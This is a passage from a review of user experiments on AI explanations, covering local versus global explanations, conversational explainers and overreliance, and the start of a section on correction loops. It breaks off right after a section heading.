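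In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked people about a program's whole strategy instead of single answers. They trained three programs to play Pacman. One learned from the normal game score, one earned points only for eating the power pills that let Pacman eat ghosts, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. They showed 133 online participants short videos of each program playing.

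The videos served as the global explanation, and each was built around five moments in the game. Half of the participants saw typical moments, and the other half saw a varied set of important moments, in which the choice of move made a large difference to the program's predicted score. Some people in each half also saw a local explanation, a green overlay marking the parts of the screen that influenced each decision. Participants then picked out the objects that mattered most to each program and chose the better player in each pair of programs.

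| Moments in the video | Overlay | Score for picking the right objects | Correct choices of the better player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | No | 1.5 | 54% |
| Typical | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.5 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

People generally did better when they saw important moments. The overlays made no significant difference on either task, though they may have helped people describe a strategy. Among those who saw the important moments, written descriptions scored 2.13 with overlays and 1.5 without, but this difference was not significant either.

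One reason may be that people hardly used the overlays, mentioning them on average in fewer than one of their three justifications. In pilot studies, some people also misread the overlays. They admired a program whose attention was spread across the screen because it seemed to consider more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. The overlays also failed to distinguish between some of a program's possible moves, so they were a poor guide to why it chose one. In the zebra experiment, by contrast, each score related directly to the answer people had to predict.

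Huber and colleagues had no local-only group because they think such a group is impossible in this setting. Someone has to choose which moments to explain, and that choice tells people something about the program's general behaviour. Similarly, a loan applicant who sees explanations of ten typical cases will form a different picture of the model from one who sees explanations of ten unusual cases, even though both see only local explanations. Experiments on local explanations therefore partly test how well the researchers chose their examples.

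### Differences that disappear after correction

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) compared local explanations, a global explanation and both together in a system that recommends computer science papers by weighting each of 15,000 words and phrases. The local explanation listed two to four terms that led the system to recommend a particular paper. The global explanation listed the 80 terms most closely related to the user's feed.

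In the first experiment, 15 researchers used the local and global versions in turn, and another 15 used a version with both. They spent up to 15 minutes improving their recommendations and then rated statements about the experience. People with both explanations agreed more strongly than those with only one that they could explain how the system should behave when its recommendations were off target. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, was 0.015 compared with the global version and 0.030 compared with the local one.

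Either result would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the hypotheses about people's ratings involved 22 comparisons. If the explanations made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 68 percent chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. After Radensky and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no result remained significant.

Radensky and colleagues recruited 30 more researchers for a second experiment, partly to confirm the finding. People rated a similar statement, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions, even before correction. They had also asked participants to explain to a software developer how to improve the recommendations, but discarded the answers because people misunderstood the question. The evidence that both explanations together help people say how to improve a system is therefore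 that one group of 15 people felt more able to do so, and nobody checked whether their suggestions would have worked.

The second experiment also tested whether people could spot the system's mistakes. Participants judged whether six recommended papers were relevant and predicted how the system would rank three others, one of which it had wrongly placed near the bottom. Accuracy did not differ significantly on either task. On one of the two topics, people with only the global list finished both tasks faster than people with both explanations. But this comparison involved 22 people and was unplanned and uncorrected. There was no similar difference on the other topic, and a follow-up with time limits did not support the result either. The experiments therefore give no firm reason to prefer global explanations for finding errors.

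The two topics do suggest when a global explanation might help. The first feed was about misinformation on social media, but the system had learned to favour papers about coronavirus and ranked other misinformation papers too low. The word "covid" in the global list made this easy to notice. The second feed was about educational technology for diverse users, and the system overlooked papers about gender. Its list contained words such as "cultural", which looked appropriate. Radensky and colleagues suggest that people notice an irrelevant term in a list more easily than the absence of a relevant one.

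An experiment with 15 people per group can easily miss a real effect. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, a difference must be about as large as one standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. The lack of significant results is therefore not good evidence that the three versions are equally useful.

The Pacman results also weaken after correction for the 17 significance tests that Huber and colleagues list. The strictest common correction would leave only one significant result, that important moments helped people with overlays pick out the right objects. Radensky and colleagues cite an early version of the experiment as showing that people did best with both kinds of explanation. The averages in the published version point that way, but when the video already showed important moments, overlays added only 0.05 to the object score and 1 percentage point to the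 choice of player.

### When a global account adds work

A longer explanation takes more effort to read, and people may not learn more from it. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023), 49 online participants read about patients whom decision trees had predicted to be at high risk of heart disease. The local explanation gave the rule that applied to the patient, while the global explanation listed every rule that led to a high-risk prediction and then named the one that applied.

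After reading, people marked the features that they thought the model used and rated the explanation. Ratings ran from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | "Uses more words than required" | Features marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, smaller tree | 0.71 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Local, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Global, smaller tree | 0.72 | 0.56 | 19% |
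| Global, larger tree | 0.74 | 0.52 | 30% |

People made more mistakes with the global text and found it much wordier, but the scoring made the global task harder. The correct answer was the set of features in the patient's rule for a local explanation, but every feature in the tree for the global text. Someone who read the global text and marked only the features that explained the patient's risk would have lost points for leaving out the rest. The global text also included the patient's rule, so the experiment compared local explanations alone with local and global explanations together.

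Some of the mistakes came from the wording. One rule gave a patient a high risk because of his weight and alcohol consumption, "even if" he was not a heavy smoker and did not have high cholesterol. The tree had checked smoking and cholesterol before it reached this rule, so both were part of the path to the decision. When explanations used this phrase in the harder scenarios, about half or more of the participants did not mark the features that followed it. Plainer wording might have prevented many of these errors without changing the scope of the explanation.

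Participants also differed in which explanation they preferred, and Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their answers. Eleven strongly preferred local explanations, and 16 strongly preferred the global text but criticised how it was written. The other 22 also rated the global text highest, but their preferences were weaker. All three groups made more errors with the global text, so giving people the explanation they liked best would often mean giving them the one on which they scored worse.

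Local and global explanations may also be most useful at different times. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes Lamia Alam's 2020 research on a simulated medical diagnosis system. Local explanations immediately made people more satisfied with decisions, whereas global ones affected how well people felt they understood the system at the end. Explanations changed trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. These findings concern how people felt, so they don't show that the explanations helped anyone predict the system better.

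Radensky and colleagues cite two other experiments in which people used local and global explanations differently. In one, on predictions of reoffending, local explanations helped people more in judging whether individual cases were fair, but people considered global ones more useful for understanding the model. In the other, data scientists found both kinds useful, but novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones.

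A global explanation seems most likely to help with questions about the whole model, such as what a Pacman program's goal is or whether an irrelevant word is influencing a feed. Most of it is unnecessary for a question about one picture or one patient, which would explain why the zebra averages did not help people predict single pictures. This conclusion is tentative because none of the four teams asked the same people both kinds of question about the same model with every combination of explanations.

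| Experiment | No explanation | Local only | Global only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrouff and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radensky and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huber and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Schrouff and colleagues included people who received no explanation. The other three experiments compared explanations only with each other, so they can't show that any of them was better than no explanation.

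### Accuracy, form and size

Researchers can mistake the effect of an explanation's accuracy for the effect of its scope. Baer and colleagues (March 2026) showed how much accuracy can matter by shifting the coloured overlays in their curve experiment. Each overlay explained one curve, but people had to work out a general rule from the practice curves. When the overlays were exact, the group's average rose clearly above chance by the seventh practice curve. The overlays marked where to look without showing which class a curve belonged to, so this is good evidence that people can learn something general from a series of local explanations.

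People predicted 69 percent of the test curves correctly with exact overlays and 62.5 percent with overlays that covered 85 percent of the correct stretch. This difference was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Reducing coverage from 85 to 70 percent clearly lowered accuracy, by 8 points, and left little room for it to fall further.

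Predictions got worse on average mostly because inaccurate explanations stopped the people who would have learned the rule from learning it. With exact overlays, some people predicted very well and others barely beat chance. When the overlays were 70 or 55 percent accurate, nobody got more than three quarters of the curves right. Fewer people also named the right pattern when they described the rule, with 4 of 50 and 2 of 48 doing so at the two lower levels of accuracy, compared with 14 and 17 of 51 at the two higher levels.

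Small errors in a local explanation may thus do little harm, while larger ones can make it almost useless. The threshold probably depends on the task, since these curves had only one peak or valley to find. The 16-point gap between the most and least accurate overlays is almost as large as the gain Schrouff and colleagues found from adding local explanations. A fair comparison of local and global explanations therefore needs both to be about equally accurate, though global explanations of complex models usually have to simplify more.

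The form of a global explanation also matters. In *Rules or Weights?* (February 2026), 340 people studied neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. They were shown a surrogate, a simpler model that approximated the network, as a decision tree, a weight for each feature, or a mixture of the two. The researchers chose test cases on which each surrogate agreed with its network 90 percent of the time. People made some predictions with the explanation in view and others from memory. They also tried to change the network's answer by altering one feature.

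| Test | Decision tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting mushrooms with the explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predicting wines from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Changing the network's answer for wines | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Neither trees nor weights were better overall. The mushroom data had more complicated relationships between features and answers, which a tree can express more easily, and its tree was slightly smaller. The wine data suited a weighted sum. Trees were also harder to remember. On both datasets, people predicted much better when they could see the tree, but they did about as well with weights from memory. A tree on the screen might therefore be better for someone who consults a model only occasionally, and weights for someone who has to anticipate it during other work.

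Changing an answer was harder than predicting one. When 24 students thought aloud in an earlier part of the project, some reused a change they had made before, such as raising the alcohol level, even though the new wine was different. The surrogates also contributed to the difficulty. A computer simulation of how people reason about the explanations did better when it moved a feature well past the surrogate's threshold, which suggests that the network's own threshold was often different. A surrogate can agree with a model on 90 percent of cases and still be a poor guide to what to change, as the loan surrogate was.

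The effect of size is less clear. In the same experiment, trees with three levels were not significantly harder than trees with two, and six weights were not significantly harder than three. In the heart disease study, errors rose from 7 to 13 percent for local explanations and from 19 to 30 percent for global ones when the trees grew from about five decision points to eight or nine. However, the larger trees also produced rules that went against common sense and needed the confusing "even if" wording. Both studies used models that fit on one screen, so they provide little evidence about additive models with thousands of terms.

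### Feeling that one understands

People rate their own understanding about the same after local and global explanations. In the heart disease study, participants rated how well they understood what the model would do for another patient. The average rating was 0.69 after reading a single patient's rule and 0.73 after reading all the high-risk rules, which was not a significant difference. Yet one patient's rule contains almost no information about patients who follow a different path through the tree.

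In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found a similar pattern with a much more recent system. In August 2026, 128 online participants looked at charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk and product defects. Four of the charts explained single predictions and three described a whole model. Participants saw every chart once alone and once with a text explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. They rated the statement "I understand how the model works" on a scale from 1 to 5.

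The average rating rose from 3.61 without the text to 3.96 with it. The rise was 0.36 for local charts and 0.32 for global ones. This difference was not significant, but Truss and colleagues point out that this does not prove the effects were equal. A more serious limitation is that the study did not test what people had learned. A clear text about one credit decision can make people feel they know how the model works without explaining how it treats other people.

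Some of the text may also have raised ratings without explaining anything. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to mention relevant improvements in accuracy, and its text for the product defect chart included the finding that such charts had helped inspectors find 93 percent of defects instead of 82 percent. That is a reason to think well of the charts, but it does not help anyone predict which circuit board the model will reject. Participants' trust in the predictions also rose, by 0.26 points, and those whose trust rose most tended to report the largest gains in understanding.

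People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most from the added text, which makes sense if it mainly helped by telling them how to read an unfamiliar chart. People must read a chart correctly to learn from it, so the text might well improve their predictions too. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and asking people to predict a few new cases after each chart.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* surveys 97 studies with people and concludes that explanations generally improve how well people feel they understand a model, but have mixed effects on tested understanding. The survey classifies only nine of the studies as measuring both felt and tested understanding. Most of the others can't show whether people's knowledge of the model increased along with their confidence.

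### What short tasks leave out

Half of the participants in the curve experiment finished within about 12 minutes. The heart disease survey took 26 minutes on average, and the comparison of rules and weights took 51. In sessions this short, people have to use what they learn about a model almost immediately. A global explanation may not be worth learning for someone who will predict a classifier's output for 40 pictures and never see it again. It could help a doctor who uses the same model for a year, forgets most individual cases and needs a general understanding of the model to recognize an odd prediction. None of these experiments tested people again days or weeks later.

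Most participants also had no basis for judging when the model was wrong. Baer and colleagues deliberately chose meaningless curves so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In the heart disease study, 82 percent of participants were 30 or younger, and Sivaprasad and colleagues note that they did not represent real patients. These choices make it easier to see what people learn from an explanation alone. But as Chen and colleagues argued, people need knowledge from outside the model to recognise its errors. A cardiologist might find a dangerous rule in a list that a 25-year-old volunteer could do little more than remember.

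The participants who remain in an experiment may also be unusually able or willing to read explanations. In the comparison of rules and weights, 300 people failed a short comprehension check, and the results cover only the 340 who took part. The zebra experiment recruited people who had worked in machine learning for about six years on average. In the Pacman experiment, people who had studied AI seemed to benefit more from the overlays when they compared programs, but each group had only four or five of them. A larger experiment would be needed to test whether expertise changes which explanations are worth combining.

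Finally, the tests rarely asked people to discover a general fault, such as a model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Radensky and colleagues' ranking task came closest, because people could work out that the system undervalued a whole group of papers. But each person had only one chance per version to put the right paper last out of three, and a guess would be correct a third of the time.

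## Experiments on asking questions and exploring a model

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what people saw. A participant who read about a patient's risk of heart disease could not ask what would happen if the patient drank less. Exploring a model lets people ask such questions. Psychologists had studied whether people learn more about how a system works by acting on it or by watching it long before researchers tested exploration with AI.

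### Acting on a system or watching it

Someone who only sees that two things always occur together can't tell whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Changing one and watching the other tests this directly. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, compared these two ways of learning in three tasks. People could infer some of the causal structure by watching, but they did substantially better when they saw the effects of changes they had made themselves.

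Lagnado and Sloman (2002), in *Learning Causal Structure*, asked 33 students to imagine that they were testing a rocket. Temperature affected pressure, and pressure affected whether the rocket launched, but temperature had no direct effect on the launch. The students didn't know this and had to pick the right causal diagram from a set of five. When they only watched, they saw 50 tests with these results:

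| Temperature | Pressure | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 16 | 4 |
| High | Low | 0 | 5 |
| Low | High | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Low | 0 | 25 |

By far the most common answer was that temperature and pressure each affected the launch separately. The students had never seen a test with low temperature and high pressure, which would have shown that high pressure was enough for a launch. In a second task with the same structure and a different cover story, they set one of the two variables themselves in each test. When they set the pressure to high, the temperature was still low about half the time, so they could now create the missing combination. After this task, 19 of the 33 students judged correctly that temperature makes no difference once the pressure is known, compared with 8 after only watching the tests.

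In four experiments in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) also found that people who intervened chose the correct structure more often. Two of the experiments ruled out differences in information as the reason. The last supported an explanation based on timing, in which people take whatever changes just after they act to be an effect of their action. Sobel and Sommerville (2010) summarise the research similarly, saying that adults learn more from their own actions than from seeing the same data without knowing which actions produced it.

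The students did poorly at the task even after intervening. They chose the correct diagram most often, but their answers were spread so widely over the five diagrams that Lagnado and Sloman couldn't distinguish them from random choices. The students also confused the system's normal behaviour with the results of their own changes. Pressure was never high at a low temperature unless someone had set it that way, yet the students judged the combination fairly likely because they had seen it. Someone who tests a lending model on invented applicants could get a similarly wrong impression of how real applicants fare.

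An AI model is also easier to study than the rocket in some ways. People already know that the inputs determine the score, not the other way round, so they don't have to work out which causes which. Most lending models also give the same score every time for the same inputs. The timing cue therefore probably matters less, but people can still benefit from changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed.

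People browsing a display of applicants would rarely find two who differ in exactly one feature, but they could create such a pair in seconds if they could edit an applicant's details. Suppose the display contains 20 applicants, each with 15 yes/no features that are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The chance that two given applicants differ in exactly one feature is 15/2¹⁵, or about 0.05 percent. With 190 possible pairs, the chance that the display contains at least one such pair is less than 9 percent.

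### How a conversational explainer answers a question

People can also explore a model by asking about it in words. A conversational explainer is a system that answers a person's questions about a model in dialogue. A well-known example is TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023 and which accepts questions in people's own words. Such a system works in three steps:

1. It matches the question to an explanation method and picks out the details that the method needs. "What if I paid off my loan?" becomes a what-if query with the loan set to "no".
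2. It runs the method on the model. For the applicant with a loan and no steady job, the loan model gives 50 instead of 30.
3. It puts the result into words, such as "Without the loan, your score would be 50."

The same applicant could ask questions that call for other methods. With a pass mark of 55, the answers would be as follows.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my score so low? | SHAP | Compared with the average score, having no steady job took off 16.25 points and having a loan took off 6.25 |
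| What would get me approved? | Counterfactual search | A steady job, which would raise the score to 70 |
| What if I paid off my loan? | Running the model on the changed input | The score would be 50 |
| How do loans affect scores in general? | Partial dependence, the average of all applicants' ICE curves | A loan lowers scores by 5 points on average |

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) and *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues) matched questions to methods in much the same way. Both drew on an existing bank of questions that people ask about AI systems.

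The first step can go wrong even when the model and the explanation methods work perfectly, because the system may pick a method that correctly answers a different question from the one the user asked. Suppose the applicant with a job and a loan asks, "Is my loan helping me?" A what-if query shows that the loan adds 10 points to her score, SHAP attributes 1.25 points to it, and the general answer is that loans lower scores by 5 points.

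Mindlin and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people click on ready-made questions. They estimated that handling typed questions the way TalkToModel does would have required about 40,000 phrases for a new dataset. Buttons make misunderstandings unlikely but limit what people can ask. A large language model can interpret typed questions without this preparation and also write the answers, but it may then introduce errors in the third step. According to *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, TalkToModel limits this risk by filling in fixed templates.

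People seem to like conversational explainers. According to He and colleagues, most participants in the original study of TalkToModel preferred it. But Mindlin and colleagues object that research on these systems had mostly collected such opinions, without rigorously testing whether people understood the model better.

### Trying out inputs

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested people's understanding of an algorithm with an interactive display rather than a conversation. They asked 199 online participants to learn how the algorithm judged applicants to a graduate school. The algorithm was a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort applicants into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

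Four groups of participants used different displays. The two static displays contained a fixed set of applicants to browse, while the two interactive ones let people change an applicant's attributes and see the new decision. One display of each kind was closed and showed only the decision. The other was open and also showed a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the decision. Since the bar chart is a local explanation, the experiment shows what exploration and local explanations add separately and together. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

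Everyone then answered 12 questions. They predicted decisions, chose the change that would most improve an applicant's chances, and worked out the effects of attributes whose names Cheng and colleagues had hidden. Hiding the names kept people from relying on general beliefs, such as that higher grades help.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 |
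| Static, closed | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, open | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, closed | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, open | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Being able to try out inputs raised scores by 1.8 questions with the closed display and 1.5 with the open one. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of about two questions, but their baseline pools the static, closed display with the list of attributes. They also report that all four displays were significantly better than the list, although the static, closed display's gain of 0.5 was not significant.

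People who experimented with a closed model scored about one question higher than people who browsed an open one. Those who could do both scored highest, and their combined benefit was nearly the sum of the two separate benefits. This is some of the more direct evidence that a combination works better than one component alone. However, the experiment used a linear model, and people can learn much less from a few trials of a model like the loan formula, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

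It is harder to say why the interactive displays worked. People using them could isolate any attribute, so they had access to far more information than those who browsed fixed applicants. They also spent over four minutes longer, an increase of roughly 60 to 70 percent. Cheng and colleagues describe this time as spent using the displays to answer the quiz, which suggests that people could consult the displays during the quiz. If so, a participant with an interactive display could enter the details from a question and read off the answer. Average scores of about 7 out of 12 suggest that few people did this consistently, but even doing it occasionally would have inflated the scores.

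Compared with the list of attributes, only the interactive displays significantly raised people's ratings of their own understanding. The bar chart improved the test scores without making people feel that they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be because the chart revealed how complicated the model was. None of the displays changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Some participants objected to a machine making the final decision about applicants, however well they understood it.

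### Choosing which explanations to read

In April 2024, Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, for an experiment. Participants studied a model that predicted whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. One group received a report containing every explanation for each case. The other group could get the same explanations one at a time by clicking on questions in a chat window.

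Participants first made predictions for ten people without help. In the learning phase, they studied ten cases with explanations, and after each one they predicted the model's answer for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the model's answers for the original ten people, without explanations. Comparing the first and last phases is similar to Hase and Bansal's method of separating what people learn from what they could already guess.

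The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the dialogue group did better on the final test. A randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore one from the report group about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the format made no difference. The reported p-value of 0.004 is consistent with a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would still give about 0.007.

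The groups did not differ significantly in the learning phase. People could apparently apply an explanation they had just seen to a nearly identical case, whether they had picked the explanation themselves or found it in a report. Dialogue had an advantage only when they had to rely on what they had learned, without help. The two groups rated their understanding about equally, so the people who had learned more didn't notice that they had.

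Participants who asked more about individual features tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.51. The best performers typically began with the most important features and then asked what would happen if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. The worst performers more often started with these what-if questions, before they had an overview. This fits the idea that an overview helps people choose what to explore. But more motivated people may both ask more questions and learn more, so these results don't prove that the questions caused the difference in scores. Strangely, the best and worst performers both rated the what-if answers as the least useful.

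The main weakness of the experiment is that Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They had good reasons for some exclusions, such as failed attention checks, but they also removed people who justified their final predictions with "Work Life Balance", a random feature that didn't affect the model. These people had used the dialogue or the report and still misunderstood the model. If one format led to more of these misunderstandings, excluding them would have made that format look better than it was. The analysed groups had 54 and 53 members, so a large imbalance in these exclusions is unlikely but still possible.

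The task was also easy to remember. In a pilot study with 80 computer science students, the model predicted diabetes from medical measurements, and participants struggled to memorise the numbers. Mindlin and colleagues therefore switched to predicting income, mostly from familiar categories such as occupation. Dialogue might help less when people have to remember exact thresholds.

### Conversation, dashboards and overreliance

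He and colleagues compared conversation with a more demanding alternative, a dashboard. Their participants decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group received only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the applicant. A third group used the same five methods through a conversation with buttons. For a fourth group, the conversation also directed people to the features on which they had based their first decision.

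These four groups had 245 members, the same number as in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility* (Aishwarya, 2023), the thesis from which the paper developed. The thesis and the paper therefore appear to report the same experiment, so their agreement is not a replication. The 2025 paper adds a follow-up group of 61 people who typed questions to a GPT-4 system that could use the five methods.

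The conversation with buttons did not significantly improve understanding compared with the dashboard, whether or not it addressed people's own reasons. On the one objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding, but their hypothesis test didn't support this.

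The objective measure is also weak. After each decision, people named the three features that had most influenced *them*, and He and colleagues checked how well these matched the features that SHAP ranked highest for the model. Someone who understood the model well but disagreed with it would get a low score, while someone who copied the top three features from a chart would get a high one even if they couldn't predict anything.

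The experiment provides better evidence about overreliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The table's third column covers cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and the fourth covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

| Help in addition to the advice | Minutes | Switched to the AI's correct answer | Kept their own correct answer | Final accuracy |
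|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Conversation with buttons | 52 | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Conversation about the person's own reasons | 45 | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Conversation with GPT-4 | 62 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People with explanations gave up correct answers much more often. More than half of the drop from 57 to 11 percent had already occurred with the dashboard, so conversation was not the main cause. The GPT-4 group still did significantly worse than the dashboard group. Final accuracy barely changed, because people with explanations also tended to accept more good advice. Anyone who accepted all the AI's advice would have scored 70 percent, better than any group's average.

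He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which made them trust the advice too much. People who rated their understanding more highly also relied on the AI more, which supports this idea. Chen and colleagues' argument suggests that the explanations also failed to prevent this overreliance because they described the model's behaviour and not whether an applicant would repay.

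### When a fluent answer is wrong

The GPT-4 group's results could have come from more persuasive wording, mistakes in the answers, or fatigue after an hour of typing. Feustel and colleagues looked at wording and mistakes more directly. They took 20 questions from real conversations about loan decisions and diabetes risk, along with a template-based system's answer to each. A GPT-4-generation model wrote a new answer from the same explanation. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated both versions from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every question.

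| Rating | Experts, template | Experts, language model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Factual correctness | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP only | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Both groups found the language model's answers far more useful, but the experts found them less accurate, especially when they described SHAP results. Laypeople noticed no significant difference in accuracy and, even for SHAP, preferred the language model's version overall.

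The SHAP errors came from how the language model read a bar chart. The original system set the chart's direction according to the prediction, so that bars on the positive side always supported a good outcome. The language model received a text version of the chart with instructions for reading it, but sometimes applied the usual convention instead and treated helpful features as harmful. An applicant who read such an answer might try to change something that was helping her.

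The average ratings are less reliable than they appear. Even the three experts who agreed with one another most agreed about factual correctness barely more than they would have by chance. Some of the templates were clumsy, and technical faults hid some of the SHAP charts. The raters also made no decisions, so the study can't show that fluent errors lead people to follow bad advice. But laypeople liked the fluent answers and didn't reliably detect their errors, which makes this explanation of the GPT-4 group's overreliance more plausible. Newer language models probably misread fewer charts, but people may be even less likely to check their answers if mistakes are rare and the wording is just as fluent.

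### A chatbot compared with written guidance

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, May 2026) is a preliminary study with 42 participants that tested whether a chatbot helps people find a model's faults. The model predicted hourly bicycle rentals. It was additive, so participants could see a curve for each feature. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately trained it on too little data, which gave it implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

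All participants used the same dashboard of predictions and curves. Half could also put questions to a language-model chatbot that had access to the prediction model. The other half had a fixed list of questions and answers about how to read the curves, covering the topics the chatbot was designed to handle. Everyone practised on 16 cases with feedback. Then, without the chatbot or the list, they made predictions for new cases and answered questions about the model.

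| Measure | Chatbot | Written guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 101 | 98 | 121 for the model |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did, although they identified only about a third of its weak regions. They may have relied on what they already knew about cycling and the weather, as one would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument. The study had no group without assistance, so it can't show whether the chatbot or the written guidance helped.

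Kruschel and colleagues write that the result would probably not change much with more participants, but that is too confident for a study of this size. On the questions about how the model works, the data are compatible with anything from the chatbot lowering scores by roughly 10 percentage points to raising them by roughly 15. Participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment but made only modest use of the assistance, which limited how much the chatbot could teach them.

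### Why the results differ

The four experiments seem to disagree about whether interaction helps, but they compared different things.

| Experiment | Interactive version | Alternative | Explanations available during the test | Effect on tested understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Editing applicants | Browsing fixed applicants | Apparently | Better |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Choosing questions | Full report | No | Better |
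| He and colleagues | Conversation with buttons | Interactive dashboard | Yes | No clear difference |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Dashboard and chatbot | Same dashboard and written guidance | Chatbot and guidance removed | No clear difference |

In the two experiments with a clear benefit, the alternative gave people little or no control over what they saw. By contrast, the dashboard tested by He and colleagues already let people choose a method and test changes to an applicant. Kruschel and colleagues' participants all had the same curves to study, and the list of answers covered much of what they might have asked the chatbot. People probably learn more when they can choose what to look at, and making that choice through conversation probably adds little. This conclusion is tentative because there are only two experiments on each side.

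Chance and the choice of test may also explain some of the disagreement. Mindlin and colleagues' result corresponds to a gain of about half a standard deviation, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. An effect of that size is well within the range consistent with Kruschel and colleagues' data. The experiment by He and colleagues had about 61 people per group and a fair chance of detecting such an effect, but its objective measure didn't involve predicting the model's answers. A replication that gave people He and colleagues' dashboard or conversation and then Mindlin and colleagues' final test would be more informative than either experiment alone.

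Extra time can't fully explain the benefits. In the study by He and colleagues, participants spent 52 minutes with the button conversation and 34 with the dashboard, yet showed no clear gain in understanding. Time may still have contributed to Cheng and colleagues' results, since people chose to spend longer with the interactive displays. A university that wants applicants to understand its algorithm might count this willingness as an advantage. But a static display might have done nearly as well if people had studied it for as long.

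Extra information could plausibly explain Cheng and colleagues' results, but not those of Mindlin and colleagues, whose report contained everything available in the dialogue. Choosing a question may have made people in the dialogue group think harder about the answer, as the psychology experiments might suggest. Or they may have found it easier to read one short answer at a time than a long report.

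Researchers could separate these possibilities by pairing participants. One person would choose the questions, and a partner would see the same questions and answers in the same order and at the same speed. If the first person learned more, choosing the questions must have helped. If both learned the same amount, and more than people given the full report, developers could get the same benefit from a well-ordered series of short explanations, without building a dialogue system.

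## Experiments in which people correct the model

Exploring a model does not fix its faults. A loan officer who discovers that an existing loan can raise an applicant's score may want to change the model. A good correction would improve the model's decisions, but few experiments on correction have tested whether correcting a model also helps people understand it better.

### The correction loop

Bruckert and colleagues use the term "mutual explanations" for the loop of explanation and correction that they designed for physicians. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a similar loop for models that don't consist of explicit rules, and called it explanatory interactive learning. Their program, CAIPI, repeats five steps:

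1. It picks an unlabelled case that would be informative for training, typically one on which the model is uncertain.
2. It shows a person the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
3. The person checks both and corrects them if necessary.
4. The program turns the corrections into new training data.
5. It retrains the model and starts again.

If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. But a prediction can be right for the wrong reasons, as when a classifier correctly labels a message as about atheism because it contains the word "Posting". Relabelling can't fix this, because the label is already correct. Instead, the person marks the word as irrelevant, and CAIPI adds copies of the message with the same label but that word changed. After retraining, the model should rely on the word less.

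The loop is designed to train models and may give people a distorted picture of them. Teso and Kersting note that the model is likely to be wrong on the cases most informative for training. A person who sees only those cases could easily underestimate the model's accuracy. The explanations can also be very poor early in training, so Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

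### Four corrections with four results

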